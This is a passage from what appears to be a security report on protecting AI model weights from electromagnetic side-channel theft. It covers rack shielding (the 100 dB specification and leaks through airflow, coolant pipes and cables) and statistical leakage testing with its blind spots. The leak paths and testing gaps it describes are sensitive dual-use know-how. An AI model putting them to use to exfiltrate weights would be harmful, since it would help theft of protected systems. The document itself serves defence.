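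Because these changes are slow or require new circuits, a metal enclosure is the most practical defence for a data centre. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires shielded racks for the systems that process the most sensitive models. The racks must meet NSA specification 94-106, usually summarised as 100 decibels (dB) of attenuation from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. The draft also requires radio shielding and power conditioning for the rooms, and forbids wireless devices.

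Every 10 dB cuts a signal's power to a tenth, so 100 dB cuts its power to one ten-billionth and its amplitude to 1/100,000. The number of measurements needed rises with the square of the drop in amplitude, so an attacker outside needs ten billion times as many. The 2 million measurements of the RTX 4090 would become 20 quadrillion, which would take over 600,000 years to collect at 1,000 a second.

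The draft leaves open whether racks need the full specification. With 60 dB, the same attack would still take about 63 years. But other signals are stronger, especially deliberate ones. A hidden transmitter on an altered network card could send data by radio, as the implants in the Moscow typewriters did. That risk is a good reason to keep the full specification.

A rack's worst opening limits how well it blocks radio emissions. If a gap lets out one millionth of the power, the rack provides 60 dB of shielding no matter how thick its walls are. At 10 GHz, a radio wave is 3 cm long, and a slot half that long leaks freely.

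- **Air** can pass through a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes. A tube much narrower than the wavelength and about four times as long as it is wide blocks roughly 100 dB. It also slows the airflow, which is a serious problem for a rack full of GPUs.
- **Cooling water** makes a metal pipe leak at lower frequencies, because radio waves are up to nine times shorter in water than in air. The pipe has to be correspondingly narrower, or divided into several small channels.
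- **Cables** are often the worst weakness. An ordinary wire picks up signals inside the rack and radiates them outside. Power cables therefore need filters at the wall, and data should leave through optical fibre without any metal in it.

Staff should measure the shielding with every pipe and cable in place, and again after repairs, because a worn door seal can make it ineffective. Shielding does not stop a recorder hidden inside the rack or change the packet sizes that *Whisper Leak* exploits.

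### Testing for leakage

The most common test compares two sets of measurements. In one set, the chip processes the same input every time, and in the other it processes random inputs. For each moment in the recordings, the tester calculates

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(variance₁/n₁ + variance₂/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of measurements. A score above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a sign of leakage. An unprotected layer on the Edge TPU scored 312.

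A score below 4.5 may only mean that the tester took too few measurements. If there is a real difference, the score grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so a score of 2 after 20,000 measurements becomes 20 after 2 million. Kurian and colleagues brought most of one layer below 4.5 with their strongest settings, but they used 20,000 measurements in that test and 100,000 in their earlier ones. Any score above about 2 that reflected a real difference would have risen above 4.5 with 100,000 measurements.

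The test also examines one moment at a time, so it can miss leaks that appear only when an attacker combines several moments, as with the two shares of a masked weight. The result can also depend on the equipment. One probe found no GPU signal above the Orin Nano's chip, but a probe sensitive to higher frequencies picked one up. On the Raspberry Pi, eight neural networks given the raw recordings identified the right word 5–7% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. After the researchers converted the same recordings into images of frequency over time, a fairly small network reached 97.2%, so a laboratory that had tried only the raw recordings might have declared the device safe.

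Failing the test doesn't prove that an attack is possible, either. Each Raspberry Pi recording has about 11 million points, and about 76 of them would pass 4.5 by chance alone. Testers should check that the same points pass 4.5 in a second set of recordings.

A buyer should therefore ask the vendor for the laboratory's test report as well as the pass result. The report should state how many measurements the laboratory took, which probes it used and where, and whether it tried combining measurements from several moments. The laboratory should have taken well over the number of measurements an attacker could collect before the device changes its key.
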